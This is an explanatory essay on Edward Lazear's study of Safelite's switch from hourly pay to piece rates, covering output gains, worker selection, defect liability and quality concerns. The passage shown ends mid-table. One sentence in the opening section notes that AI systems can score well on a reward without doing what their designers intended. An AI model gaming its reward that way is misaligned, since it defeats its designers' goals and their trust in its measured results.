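# Lazear's Safelite study: a case where paying for measured output worked

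## Safelite and its switch from hourly wages to pay per windshield

In 1994 and 1995 Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car windshields in the United States, stopped paying its installers by the hour and began paying them for each piece of glass they fitted. The Stanford economist Edward Lazear studied the firm's records and found that output per worker rose by about 44 percent, partly because the same people did more work and partly because the workforce changed.

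Economists call this kind of pay a piece rate, which Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, defines as payment on the basis of output. Safelite's unit of output was one installed piece of car glass. The number of installations is a proxy, a measured quantity that an employer rewards in place of the goal itself. Safelite wanted sound installations and insurers who kept sending it work, and the number installed captures only part of that. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the warning that a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once it becomes a target. A firm that pays per windshield may get more installations of lower quality. Researchers raise the same warning about AI systems, which can score well on a reward without doing what their designers intended. Safelite is a good test of the warning because it made a very simple count its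 target and seems to have got most of what it wanted, under a plan that also made installers bear the cost of their own faulty work.

### The firm before the change

Bud Glassman and Art Lankin gave up a salvage business to open their first glass shop in Wichita, Kansas, in 1947. According to Gasbarre's *Safelite Glass Corp*, Royal Industries bought the firm in 1968, the conglomerate Lear Siegler took over Royal in 1976, and the New York investment firm Forstmann Little bought Lear Siegler for $2.1 billion in 1987. Forstmann Little sold the rest of the conglomerate but kept Safelite.

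The new owners wanted a national chain, and Safelite grew from 250 stores to 550 between 1987 and 1989. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* (Hall, Lazear and Madigan, 2000), a Harvard Business School teaching case that relies heavily on managers' recollections, reports that the firm gave junior managers incentives to open as many stores as they could. John Barlow, who later ran the company, remembered a man in Atlanta who was trying to open eleven stores by November to earn an $11,000 bonus. Many of the new stores were in poor locations, and Barlow joked that a customer needed a compass and a flashlight to find one. Safelite had therefore already tried paying for a count, with much the result one would expect from Goodhart's law.

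In 1991 Forstmann Little brought in new managers. Garen Staglin, the new chief executive, came from a company that sold computer services to car insurers, and he saw that Safelite could make money by handling the insurers' paperwork. By Safelite's estimate, broken glass accounted for about a third of all car insurance claims but only 5 or 6 percent of what the insurers spent. *Paid by the Widget, and Proud* (Passell 1996), a *New York Times* article on the pay plan, reports that processing a claim could add 30 percent to a $300 repair bill. Safelite offered to process the claims for the insurers. When a driver with a cracked windshield called the insurer, the call went straight to a Safelite call center, where a clerk checked the policy and booked the repair, often with Safelite itself. This brought Safelite more and more repair work, which mattered later because a firm whose installers suddenly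 get more done must either find more work or lay people off.

Customers also increasingly wanted repairs done at home or at work, and by 1993 Safelite was doing 44 percent of its jobs there, from vans. Under the old structure, each store had its own trucks and its own profit target, so a truck might drive fifty miles, passing two other Safelite stores, to reach a customer. Barlow recalled that each truck did about one job a day. He regrouped the stores into "markets", roughly one per metropolitan area, each with a central warehouse, a telephone unit and a dispatch center that assigned the jobs.

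Safelite coordinated its operations through a computer network that tracked glass, appointments and bills. Because the network recorded every job, it also showed how many pieces of glass each installer fitted. Lazear points out that the firm had built the system for other purposes, chiefly to control inventory and shorten delays. The measure on which Safelite later based pay therefore cost little extra to collect.

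### Two and a half windshields a day

Managers watched units per day, the number of windshields and other car windows that one installer fits in an eight-hour day. Once the tracking system was fully running, it showed an average of about 2.5, although fitting a windshield generally took less than an hour. Barlow wanted to know what the installers were doing with the rest of the day, and he told Passell that the firm had its own "glass ceiling" of three jobs.

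His arithmetic left out travel, as he acknowledged, and with nearly half the jobs at the customer's address there was a good deal of it. Some installers plainly did not try very hard; one manager complained about the time they spent playing pinochle. But Hall and colleagues also list causes that had little to do with effort:

- Installers often could not find the customer. Sometimes the customer had gone elsewhere, sometimes the directions were wrong, and sometimes the installer had not used the directions he had.
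- Between 10 and 20 percent of the time the warehouse supplied the wrong part. An installer who failed to check before leaving discovered this in the customer's driveway. The job then had to go back on the schedule, and some customers simply went to a competitor.
- Installers said that some dispatchers "didn't hustle" and shared the jobs out equally instead of giving more to the people who worked fastest.

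A piece rate can reduce some of these problems, because it gives an installer a reason to read the directions and check the glass before he drives off with it. But it cannot make the warehouse pick the right windshield, and it does not help a fast installer whose dispatcher gives him the same number of jobs as everyone else. The 2.5 figure therefore measured the whole operation as well as the individual installer.

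### How the Performance Pay Plan worked

Barlow designed the Performance Pay Plan in early 1993. He had started out selling tires on commission at Sears, where his earnings depended on how quickly the fitters worked, and he used to put about $50 of a $200 bonus into a pot for them. He wanted everyone at Safelite on some kind of incentive.

Safelite could instead have kept hourly wages and required more windshields from each installer. *Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) explains that this would have driven out many of the slower installers. Installers differed in how hard they were willing to work, and a higher quota for all, even with a raise, would have been hardest on the slower ones. Losing them was a serious concern because, as Safelite's executives put it, a rival could lure an installer away with "a buck and a truck", meaning a dollar more an hour and a company truck to drive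 home. A piece rate let installers who wanted to earn more do so, while the others could keep working at a slower pace for less.

Each week the firm worked out an installer's pay as follows.

1. It counted the glass units he had fitted and multiplied each by a rate. Lazear gives the average as $20. Passell reports $19 to $23 for work in the shop or at a customer's home.
2. The rate depended on the customer and the region. In an expensive area such as Chicago or Atlanta, an ordinary retail job paid $19, a commercial job $15 and a rental car $10, with slightly more for difficult retail glass. Rental companies had many cars standing in one lot, so an installer could do several without driving anywhere.
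3. It added payments for other work, such as repairing a chipped windshield, and commissions on things he sold, from $1 for a set of wipers to 10 percent of the invoice for an alarm.
4. It compared the total with a guaranteed wage for the hours he had worked, and paid whichever was higher.

Weekly pay was max(*F* × *h*, *P*), where *F* is the guaranteed hourly wage, *h* the hours worked and *P* the week's earnings at piece rates. Shaw and Lazear describe the rate as $20 per windshield "above the minimum pay", which is equivalent once an installer's piece-rate earnings have reached the guarantee.

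The accounts differ on the level of the guarantee, *F*. Barlow first proposed guaranteeing each installer his old hourly wage for twelve weeks, then cutting the guarantee by about 30 percent. Experienced installers made $10 to $12 an hour at the time, so the guarantee for a man earning $11 would have fallen to about $7.70. Hall and colleagues end their case with the managers still arguing over whether to go ahead with this plan nationally. Lazear, working from the firm's data, reports a guarantee of about $11 an hour, roughly the former wage, and mentions no cut. Most likely, the managers dropped the cut or made it much smaller. Gasbarre adds that Safelite offered the guarantee to satisfy its unionized employees, about a tenth of the workforce.

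Safelite introduced the plan market by market. In January 1994 every installer was on hourly wages, and by June 1995 all were on the plan. Lazear puts the phase-in at 18 months in his 1996 paper, though his data cover 19, and his later paper with Shaw uses 19. The papers also differ on the order. In the first, low-wage areas switched first, while the second describes the rollout as gradual and random. The order matters because if local wages decided who switched early, the early group may have differed from the late one in other ways too.

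### What a week's work paid

To win installers over, Safelite handed out a worksheet with a sample week, which Hall and colleagues reproduce in condensed form.

| Work in the sample week | Pay |
|---|---|
| 2 side or rear windows a day at $19, for five days | $190.00 |
| 3 windshields a day at $20, for five days | $300.00 |
| 1 job removing and refitting glass | $25.51 |
| 1 sliding truck window installed | $12.00 |
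| 5 windshield repairs at $15 | $75.00 |
| Commission on 1 truck window and 2 sets of wipers | $6.45 |
| **Total for 40 hours** | **$608.96** |

That comes to $15.22 an hour, a large raise for someone earning $11. But the hypothetical installer fits five units a day, twice the average that had dismayed Barlow. At 2.5 units a day, with the same repairs and sales, he would earn $363.96 a week, or $9.10 an hour. Without the guarantee, an average installer who kept working the same way would have earned less at piece rates than he did before.

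The guarantee also weakened the incentive. Here is a 40-hour week under the floor Lazear reports and under a floor 30 percent lower, assuming $20 for every unit and ignoring repairs and commissions.

| Glass units in the week | Earnings at piece rates | Pay with $11.00 floor | Pay with $7.70 floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $240 | $440 | $308 |
| 15 | $300 | $440 | $308 |
| 16 | $320 | $440 | $320 |
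| 22 | $440 | $440 | $440 |
| 25 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

An installer who fits three windshields a day, or fifteen a week, earns $440 with the $11 floor, and his pay doesn't rise until the twenty-third windshield. With the lower floor, the sixteenth windshield adds $12 to his pay and each one after that adds the full $20. Besides saving money, Barlow's proposed cut would therefore have put far more installers in the range where an extra job raised their pay. Repairs and sales lower the threshold, and with the extras from the sample week, an installer clears the $11 floor at about seventeen windshields.

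Lazear found that some installers were paid only the guaranteed minimum in every month after the plan began. Safelite's treasurer, Bill Rapp, told Passell that two-thirds earned more than the minimum in a typical month and that almost all did in the long run. Pressure on those who stayed at the minimum had to come from something other than the piece rate. Rapp said the firm treated an installer who kept relying on the guarantee as "a management problem", and Lazear assumes that the old minimum standard of output still applied.

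### "Finding a way to pay them less"

Some installers welcomed the plan, including men who had worked under similar schemes at other glass companies. Many of the others focused on the 30 percent. Sonny Gassiot, who managed Safelite's operations in New Orleans, said they took the plan to mean that the company would cut their pay and they could make up the difference. Doug Herron, the finance chief, recalled people thinking the exercise was about "finding a way to pay them less". District managers warned that installers would leave in large numbers.

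The worry was reasonable, because bad weather could wipe out a day's jobs and demand fell every winter. An installer's pay would also depend on warehouse drivers and telephone clerks who were not on the plan and lost nothing when they sent him to the wrong street. Scott McHardy, the compensation manager, conceded that much of this was beyond the installers' control and that men with families could not gamble with their income.

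The economist Daniel Hamermesh described to Passell another, older fear about piece rates, that once employers find out how much their best people can produce, they will demand more for the same money. Safelite pledged not to do this to its installers, and Lazear thought the pledge crucial.

Installers who stayed and worked fast earned good money. Mike Darrah, an installer in Olympia, Washington, started at $7.50 an hour in 1994 and was averaging $20 two years later. Of 928 installers without management duties, 216 earned more than $30,000 in 1995, and on average installers made about 15 percent more than their guaranteed minimum. However, the men Passell quotes were satisfied and still with the firm, and his article includes no interviews with those who had left.

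Two decades later, Safelite was still using the plan in California, with hourly pay as an advance against the week's piece-rate earnings, according to Inquirer's *Paid per piece?*, an employment lawyer's column. Technicians there sued, arguing that pay per job left them without proper pay for driving and paperwork, Top Class Actions reports. These were the same hours between windshields that had puzzled Barlow. California law requires employers to pay at least the minimum wage for every hour worked, and they can't meet that requirement by averaging productive hours with unproductive ones. In 2017 the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to dismiss the case, *Ontiveros v. Safelite Fulfillment, Inc*, and Safelite later agreed to pay $8.2 million to settle it.

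## How much output rose, and how far effort and selection explain it

A piece rate does not necessarily raise output, because a firm that pays by the hour can require a minimum output higher than what its workers would choose to produce at a given rate per unit. Lazear therefore began his 1996 paper with a model of who takes the job under each kind of pay and how much they produce.

### Who takes the job, and how much he does

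In the model, an installer cares about his income minus the burden of the work:

utility = income − *C*(*e*)/*A*

Here *e* is an installer's output, *C*(*e*) is the burden of producing it and *A* is his ability. Each extra unit is harder to produce than the one before, and a more able installer finds any given output easier to produce. Ability includes ambition and stamina as well as skill.

Under hourly pay, the firm sets a wage *W* and a minimum output *e*₀, and it fires people who consistently fall short. Nobody gains by exceeding the minimum, so everyone produces exactly *e*₀. The wage and the minimum also determine who wants the job. For the least able installer who accepts it, with ability *A*₀, the wage just compensates for the work, so *W* = *C*(*e*₀)/*A*₀. The most able people can do better at firms that pay for output, so they go there. The hourly firm is left with workers from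 the middle of the ability range, and its minimum is too demanding for the least able of them and too easy for the most able.

In this notation, the Performance Pay Plan becomes max[*W*, *be* − *K*], where *W* is now the guaranteed wage, *b* is the piece rate and *K* is a fixed deduction that Safelite's formula didn't include. An installer earning the piece rate keeps working until the burden of producing one more unit equals the pay for it, so *C*′(*e*)/*A* = *b*. A more able installer reaches that point at a higher level of output.

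Many installers won't find it worthwhile to work for the piece rate. A man who fits 2.5 units in an eight-hour day collects $88 under a guarantee of $11 an hour. If he doubles his output to five units, he collects $100 at $20 a unit. He will do that for an extra $12 only if the work comes easily to him. The others stay at the old minimum and take the guarantee.

The effort effect raises average output as long as there are some installers of each kind, because nobody may drop below *e*₀ and some people now exceed it. The selection effect raises average ability, because the job becomes more attractive to very fast workers, who now join or stay, but no more attractive to people too slow for the old minimum. Output also becomes more spread out, since people of different ability no longer all produce the same amount and the workforce now includes abler people.

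The guarantee matters for the prediction about ability. Lazear points out that if everyone worked at piece rates, people too slow to meet the old minimum might take the job and lower average ability.

### 36 percent or 44 percent

Safelite gave Lazear monthly records for January 1994 to July 1995. They cover 3,707 installers, with about 2,040 in an average month. Many installers worked under both kinds of pay. After dropping partial months, Lazear had 31,104 monthly observations.

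| Per installer | Hourly wages | Performance Pay Plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per day | 2.69 | 3.23 | +20% |
| Standard deviation of units per day | 1.41 | 1.58 | +12% |
| Paid sick hours per month | 0.60 | 0.25 | −58% |
| Pay received per month | $2,226 | $2,279 | +2% |
| Pay per glass unit installed | $44.48 | $35.23 | −21% |

Demand for car glass varies with the weather and with how much people drive. To allow for this, Lazear regressed the logarithm of units per day on an indicator for the plan, with controls for month and year. The coefficient was 0.36. He then added a control for each worker, which removes lasting differences between installers. The coefficient, now based on how the same installer's output changed when his pay plan changed, fell to 0.20.

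The 1996 paper reports these coefficients as gains of 36 and 20 percent, an approximation that is close only for small coefficients. Because they come from a regression on logarithms, the exact gains are *e*^0.36 − 1, or 43 percent, and *e*^0.20 − 1, or 22 percent, where *e* is about 2.718. The main figure in the version Lazear published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000 is 44 percent. Nearly all of the apparent increase between the two versions therefore comes from this conversion, and rounding could account for the last percentage point, since a coefficient of 0.365 gives 44 percent.

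About half of the total gain came from the same people producing more. The remaining 0.16 of the coefficient amounts to a further 17 percent. In 1996 Lazear attributed some of this to the order in which Safelite introduced the plan, rather than to selection. For instance, if the areas that switched early already had faster installers, their speed would inflate the plan's estimated effect in the regression without worker controls.

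### Who left and who joined

About 3.5 percent of installers left in an average month, and the plan raised this by about 0.7 percentage points. Slow installers accounted for most of the increase. Lazear's coefficients imply that an installer who fitted three units a day became about 0.6 percentage points more likely to leave in a given month. They also imply that the effect disappeared at five units a day, a pace that fewer than one installer in ten reached. The plan seems to have driven out slow workers more than it retained fast ones.

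The evidence on who left is much weaker than the evidence on output. The estimated difference between fast and slow installers is only about twice its standard error. Lazear's measure also counts both quits and firings, and he thought the firm might have become less willing to keep men who repeatedly relied on the guarantee.

Once on the plan, installers who had joined under hourly pay averaged 3.17 units a day, and those who joined later averaged 3.00. The later group had less experience, which matters because Shaw and Lazear followed 1,225 people who started during the period and found that output rose by 53 percent in the first year on the job. Since the newcomers were only 5 percent behind with so much still to learn, they were probably abler than earlier recruits had been at the same stage. In their first month, people hired on the plan fitted 2.12 units a day, against 1.34 for people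 hired on hourly wages. Some of that gap must be due to effort, however, because the newcomers on the plan also had more reason to work fast.

Sick leave is a small example of selection. Paid sick time fell by more than half, from 36 minutes a month to 15. Both figures are low because few installers were eligible for it. The fall almost disappeared when Lazear controlled for the individual worker, because the same people took about as much sick leave as before and those who took the most had left.

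A recent experiment tests selection more directly. In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026), workers could either stay on a piece rate or accept an hourly wage, and the researchers varied the hourly wage. As it fell, the most productive hourly workers moved to the piece rate, as Lazear's model predicts. This lowered average output among those who remained on hourly pay. It seems to have lowered the average on the piece rate too, because the workers who moved were less productive than those already there, but this second result was statistically weak.

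Firms can gain a good deal from selection because people in the same job differ so much in productivity. *People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025) cites research on supermarket cashiers whose pay did not depend on performance. Cashiers at the 90th percentile processed about 21 percent more than those at the 10th.

But when a firm gains from selection, other firms may lose. Lazear and Shaw (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, explain that when a firm pays everyone the average, its best workers leave for a firm that measures what they produce. If Safelite attracted fast installers from other glass shops, those shops lost them. Other shops lost no workers when Safelite's existing installers worked harder.

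### Pay and profit

Lazear ran the same regressions on daily pay. The coefficient was 0.066 without worker controls and 0.096 with them. A given installer therefore earned about 10 percent more for producing about 22 percent more, and Lazear concluded that workers kept roughly half of the gain from their extra output. For the same installer, labor cost per unit fell by about 10 percent.

Across the whole workforce, the same calculation gives a fall of about 25 percent, and the simple averages give 21 percent. Both figures probably overstate the plan's effect. If low-wage areas did switch first, they account for a large share of the months on the plan, and labor would have looked cheaper in those months even if nobody had worked faster.

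Lower labor costs don't guarantee higher profits, since each extra job also needs a windshield and usually a trip in a van. In 1996 Lazear had no data on what the plan cost to run. He thought other costs had probably not used up the gain, and he noted that Safelite's earnings had risen substantially, though perhaps for other reasons. In 2000 he wrote that profits had increased with the change. He concluded that Safelite had apparently been using the wrong pay system before.

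### Did the pay plan cause the increase?

The simple averages differ by 20 percent, less than half of the 43 percent from the first regression. Some of the gap may arise because the regression uses logarithms, which measure proportional changes, so a beginner who goes from one unit a day to two counts as much as a veteran who goes from four to eight. Most of the rest must come from the month and year controls, which imply that output would have fallen if Safelite had kept hourly pay. Lazear does not explain why. For a reader who distrusts those controls, the estimated gain from effort and selection together is 20 percent.

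Lazear also compares the most common daily output in January 1994, which was between two and three units, with that in June 1995, which was between three and four. January falls in the slack season, so some of that increase would have happened even without the change in pay.

The prediction about the spread of output held only moderately well. The standard deviation rose, but proportionally less than the average, so the spread narrowed slightly relative to the average. The model also implies that hourly workers should all have produced the same minimum, but their output varied widely. Much of that variation presumably came from things the model leaves out, such as experience, local demand and the dispatchers.

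A more serious problem is that something else may have changed at the same time as pay. The worker, month and year controls account for lasting differences between installers and for changes that affected the whole firm at once, but not for a change that reached each market at about the same time as the plan. Hall and colleagues describe two changes that could have done so, the move to central dispatching and the growing flow of jobs from insurers. If a market got its dispatch center and its new pay plan in the same season, Lazear's estimate would include the effect of both. Hall and colleagues do not say when each market was reorganized, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

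If Safelite chose the order of the rollout at random, as Shaw and Lazear say, such coincidences should roughly even out. If low-wage areas went first, the estimate of 0.20 is still sound unless output in those areas was already growing faster or slower than elsewhere. The estimate of 0.36 is more easily biased, because without worker controls it is affected by any lasting difference between early and late areas. The effort effect is therefore better established than the selection effect. Even so, Lazear overstated the case when he wrote that the 0.20 could only reflect incentives. His standard error of 0.01 is probably also too small, because installers in the same market shared weather and a warehouse and switched to the plan together.

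Learning on the job is a weaker objection to crediting the plan with the rise in output. A worker hired in mid-1994 and moved to the plan in early 1995 would have become faster under any pay system. Shaw and Lazear allowed for this by estimating a learning curve along with the effect of the plan, and they still found that hourly workers became 18 percent more productive when they moved to it. They used the same firm's records, so their result checks Lazear's method but doesn't provide evidence from a second firm.

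One weakness in the method probably makes it understate the plan's effect. Many installers had already switched by early 1995, and the regression partly uses them as a comparison group for those who switched late. If the early group was still improving, the late group's gain would look too small.

Lazear also considered the Hawthorne effect, the idea that almost any change at work raises output for a while. Such a gain should fade, but in a third regression the coefficient was 0.29 when an installer switched and 0.55 a year later. This makes a temporary boost unlikely, but the regression had no worker controls, and Lazear acknowledges in a footnote that the growth may come from slow installers leaving faster under the plan. The regression also doesn't rule out better dispatching, whose benefits could have grown over time too.

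Some of the extra output may have come from pressure by managers rather than from the piece rate itself, because the guarantee meant that an extra windshield did not always raise an installer's pay. On the plan, installers earned an average of $1,841 a month by the piece-rate formula. Installers in the records worked an average of about 172 hours a month, for which an $11 hourly guarantee comes to $1,892. A typical installer was therefore close to the point at which an extra windshield began to raise his pay, and many were below it.

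### An experiment with tree planters

An experiment avoids most of these problems because the researcher decides how each worker is paid. Shearer (2004), *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, reports one at a tree-planting company in British Columbia that normally paid by the tree. Shearer picked nine of its planters at random, all men, and chose three blocks of land, each with fairly uniform terrain. He divided each block into two parts, one planted at piece rates and the other at a fixed daily wage. Each man started on a randomly assigned type of pay and worked the same number of days under both. The planters did not know about the experiment. The company told them it had not agreed on a price per tree for some of the land.

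In Shearer's study, the men planted an average of 1,256 trees a day at piece rates and 1,037 at fixed wages. After Shearer allowed for differences between the blocks, the gain was just under 20 percent, with a standard error of about two percentage points. Selection can't explain any of the gain, because the same men worked under both kinds of pay. The standard deviation of daily output was twice as high at piece rates, which supports Lazear's prediction about the spread of output better than his own data do.

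This is close to Lazear's 22 percent for a given installer, and it makes an effort effect of that size at Safelite much easier to believe. The match is partly luck, though, because the gain was 8 percent on one block and 31 percent on another, and one planter averaged only 15 more trees a day at piece rates while another averaged 407 more. The planters were also used to piece rates and were on fixed wages only briefly, whereas Safelite's installers moved from wages to piece rates and stayed on them. And unlike the installers, the planters had no guaranteed wage, so every tree they planted at piece rates raised their pay.

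Shearer's results also show that a gain in output can be a poor guide to an employer's costs. In the experiment, labor cost per tree was 13 percent lower under piece rates than under fixed wages. But workers should accept lower pay for less effort, and Shearer calculated that moving permanently to a suitably lower fixed wage would raise the company's cost per tree by only 2.7 percent.

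## Why installers did not simply work faster and worse

An installer on a piece rate can earn more by fitting more glass units, and he can do that in two ways. He can waste less of the day, or he can rush each job by cleaning the frame less thoroughly, handling the glass roughly or skipping the check for leaks.

When an employer rewards only some parts of a job, workers neglect the others, which economists call the multitask problem. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides his attention among several tasks and minds only the total amount he has to give. Higher pay for one task then draws attention away from the rest. The harder it is to measure one task, the less an employer should pay for results on the tasks that compete with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the employer could easily count part of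 the work. Critics of paying teachers by test scores had made a similar argument, that teachers may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

Holmström and Milgrom add that even when quality checks prevent shoddy work, workers on piece rates may still abuse the machines they share if nobody charges them for the wear.

### When a measure is worth rewarding

Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) studies contracts that reward something other than the employer's real goal. How well such a contract works depends on whether the worker's effort moves the measure and the goal together. A correlation between the two isn't enough, because something other than effort can raise both. A hailstorm, for example, increases both the number of windshields Safelite fits and its profits, but the firm can't infer from this whether profits will rise when an installer tries to raise his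 own count.

In a simple version of the model, the worker sees what each situation calls for before he chooses his effort *a*, but the employer does not see it. An extra unit of effort adds *V*ₐ to the value of the work and *P*ₐ to the measure, and both amounts vary by situation. Effort costs the worker *a*²/2. He receives a fixed sum plus a rate *b* for each unit of the measure. The best *b* follows in three steps, where E means the average over all situations.

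1. An extra unit of effort earns the worker *bP*ₐ and costs him *a*, so he chooses *a* = *bP*ₐ.
2. On average, the value of his effort minus its cost is then *b*E[*V*ₐ*P*ₐ] − *b*²E[*P*ₐ²]/2.
3. The employer can adjust the fixed sum until the worker is just willing to take the job, so it gains by making this difference as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives *b*\* = E[*V*ₐ*P*ₐ]/E[*P*ₐ²].

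The numerator in the formula for the best rate is large when the effort that raises the measure also raises the value of the work. If that effort often does harm instead, the best rate is low and can fall to zero.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in half of all situations a windshield installer's extra effort produces another sound installation, so that *V*ₐ and *P*ₐ are both 1. In the other half, the effort goes into rushing, which still adds 1 to the count but lowers the value of the work by 0.5. The best rate is then only 0.25. Now suppose the firm charges the installer for faulty work, and the charge cancels whatever he gains by rushing. *P*ₐ falls to zero in the second half, and the best rate rises to 1, four times as high, because the measure now reflects faulty work as well as the count.

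### What a faulty windshield cost the installer

Safelite did charge its installers. Lazear explains that most quality problems soon came to light as broken windshields, and that the firm could easily tell who had fitted the glass. He describes two forms of defect liability:

- The original installer refitted the windshield on his own time and paid Safelite for the new glass before he got any more paying jobs.
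- Safelite picked an installer at random from the same shop to do the repair without pay. The men knew whose work they were fixing, and they pressed anyone who caused too many repairs to improve or resign.

Under the first arrangement, a careless installer bears the whole cost of his mistake. Under the second, he bears it only if he is drawn to do the repair, so his colleagues have to supply the rest of the incentive. They could probably do this best in small shops, where everyone would soon know who was careless. Hall and colleagues list stores with two or three installers and dispatch centers with as many as thirty, where an installer might have a one-in-thirty chance of repairing his own mistake.

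When each rule applied is unclear. Lazear, writing in July 1996, describes both in the present tense without dates, so one may have replaced the other, or different shops may have used different rules. Passell, writing a month earlier, mentions only the first, under which the installer covered the cost himself.

By the 2010s Safelite was using a milder rule, which the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California describes in its *Ontiveros* ruling. When a customer made a warranty claim, the firm deducted the piece rate for the repair from the original installer's pay and gave it to whoever did the repair. Until late February 2012, it did this even if the glass itself was defective, which added to installers' risk without giving them any reason to work more carefully. Safelite then stopped making deductions for product faults. The court found even the earlier version lawful because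 the installers had agreed to it.

Safelite also rewarded good work. According to Passell, it telephoned one customer in ten after the job, sent each installer a monthly report on his performance, and offered cash bonuses to those with high ratings. These calls can pick up complaints that never lead to a repair, such as a late arrival or broken glass left on the seats. But one month of calls reveals little about one installer, and a year's ratings would be a much better guide. An installer who fits three units a day does about sixty jobs a month, so Safelite would call about six of his customers. Even if one in ten of his jobs had a fault, there would be a better than even chance that none of those six jobs was faulty.

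The memo announcing the plan to installers gave quality less prominence. It promised to maintain "our focus on quality installations", but also told them, "The more Safelite products you install and sell, the more money you earn!" It did not mention charges for faulty work.

### When haste pays

These charges could deter hasty work only if the firm found enough of the defects. In an invented example, an installer earns $20 a job. Careful work takes him 60 minutes and leaves a defect in 2 percent of jobs, while hasty work takes 45 minutes and leaves a defect in 10 percent. For each defect the firm detects, he pays $150 for glass and works an hour unpaid.

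If *t* is the time a job takes in hours, *p* the share of jobs with a defect and *d* the share of defects detected, then

hourly earnings = (20 − 150*pd*)/(*t* + *pd*)

| Defects charged to the installer | Careful work, per hour | Hasty work, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $26.67 |
| One in five | $19.32 | $22.08 |
| 35 percent | $18.82 | $18.79 |
| All | $16.67 | $5.88 |

A hasty installer earns a third more than a careful one if installers aren't liable for defects, but only about a third as much as the careful one if they are liable and the firm detects every defect. Rushing stops being profitable when the firm detects about 35 percent of defects, so checks can miss most defects and still keep installers careful if the charge is high enough. If the firm detects only one defect in five, it can get the same result by raising the charge for glass from $150 to about $275. But careful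 installers sometimes leave defects too, so a higher charge makes their pay less predictable.

Safelite's later rule would not deter haste in this example. If a detected defect costs the installer only the $20 for that job, and a colleague is paid to do the repair, careful work earns $19.60 an hour and hasty work $24.00, even when the firm finds every defect. An installer with a 10 percent defect rate loses at most 10 percent of his piece-rate earnings, which is less than he gains by working faster. A firm using this rule would need another deterrent, such as customer ratings or the threat of dismissal.

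In the later plan, the deduction for failed work came out of an installer's piece-rate earnings. If those were already below his guaranteed hourly pay, he lost nothing when his work failed, but he also had little to gain from rushing unless it would lift his earnings above the guarantee.

An installer's belief about how often his faults will be caught matters as much as the true rate. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, hired temporary workers for two days to prepare fundraising letters. Some received a flat $9 an hour and others $8 plus 20 cents an envelope. If the multitask problem applied, the second group should have produced more envelopes and made more mistakes. They produced about as many envelopes as the first group, and their work was better. The researchers' explanation is that the workers didn't know how closely they would be checked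 and assumed that an employer who bothered to count envelopes would also notice mistakes. That assumption might not last long at Safelite, where an installer fitting hundreds of windshields a year would learn how many of his faults came back to him.

### What customers noticed

The best direct evidence on quality comes from Safeco Insurance, one of Safelite's largest customers. Jim Clark, who ran Safeco's physical-damage claims, told Passell that the share of its policyholders who were "very satisfied" with Safelite's service had risen from about 85 percent to about 95 percent since the plan began. If installers had been botching many jobs, that share would probably have fallen.

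Still, this is one insurer's recollection in round numbers. Over the same years, Safelite also changed how it answered calls and dispatched its vans, and a customer who gets an early appointment and a polite installer may be very satisfied even if the windshield is poorly bonded. We therefore can't confidently credit the pay plan with the improvement, though the insurer's account is better evidence that service did not get noticeably worse.

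Lazear's 1996 paper explains why installers had reason to take care, but it has no defect rates to show whether they broke more windshields or returned to more jobs than before. Counts of repairs before and after each market switched to piece rates would have settled much of this. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite the version Lazear published in 2000 among studies that found measured quality about the same under piece rates as under fixed pay. They also point out a bias in such studies. Researchers can compare quality only where it was recorded, and managers with the same records can reward good work or punish bad work, so the firms where piece rates harm quality most may be the ones without usable records.

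Lazear said the case for piece rates was especially strong at Safelite because the firm could count output easily, detect faults and identify who was responsible. He thought piece rates might suit managerial and professional jobs less well.

### Faults that appear only in a crash

Drivers notice a cracked windshield at once and a leak in the next heavy rain, but a weak bond between the glass and the car can go unnoticed for years, perhaps forever if the driver never has a crash. In a crash, the windshield helps protect the people inside only if the adhesive holds.

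Poor installation was a problem throughout the trade. In an undercover investigation, ABC News (2000) had several windshields replaced and showed many of the mistakes that installers often made. It reported an "open secret" in the industry that many of the 11 million windshields installed each year were put in incorrectly, which could leave cars unsafe. These findings show that customers could accept a great deal of bad work without knowing it. They concern the industry as a whole, of which Safelite had about 12 percent in 1993, and are not evidence that Safelite's work was worse than other firms' or that piece rates were to blame.

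Defect liability does little to prevent such faults. If the firm finds only one in a hundred, the hasty installer in the example earns $26.43 an hour and the careful one $19.97, almost what each would earn without liability. The telephone survey doesn't help either, because the customer knows no more than the firm.

Charging installers for visible faults could still protect the adhesive bond indirectly. If hurrying both breaks glass and spoils the adhesive, an installer who slows down to avoid breakage will also spoil fewer bonds. But if the two kinds of care compete for his time, he may check for scratches and leaks and spend less time preparing the frame. Holmström and Milgrom's model would then apply again, with the bond as the neglected part of the job. Lazear's data don't show which happened.

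Motivation is only part of the problem. ABC News reported that installers often didn't realize their work could leave a car unsafe. Charges and bonuses won't make installers correct mistakes they don't recognize, so a firm also needs to train them and have someone inspect the job while it is under way.

### Hours the piece rate did not count

An installer's week also includes driving, meetings and cleaning, and the piece rate pays for none of them. The multitask problem implies that he will neglect this work. A manager can order him to do it, but then he may do it without pay, which was the main complaint in the *Ontiveros* case.

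Yadir Ontiveros became a Safelite installer in 2013 and sued the company in 2015 on behalf of himself and other installers in California. By then the plan paid $34.50 for most replacement windshields, and his hourly guarantee was between $13.20 and $15.00. He said he routinely had to attend meetings, clean the shop, put away glass, and service and wash the company's vehicles.

Judge Dolly Gee of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California used two hypothetical employees to show the difficulty. Both complete 30 jobs in 40 hours, and the second then spends seven hours on Saturday cleaning the warehouse.

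| | First employee | Second employee |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 40 | 47 |
| Hourly pay at $13, with overtime | $520.00 | $656.50 |
| Top-up to piece-rate earnings | $515.00 | $378.50 |
| **Total pay** | **$1,035.00** | **$1,035.00** |

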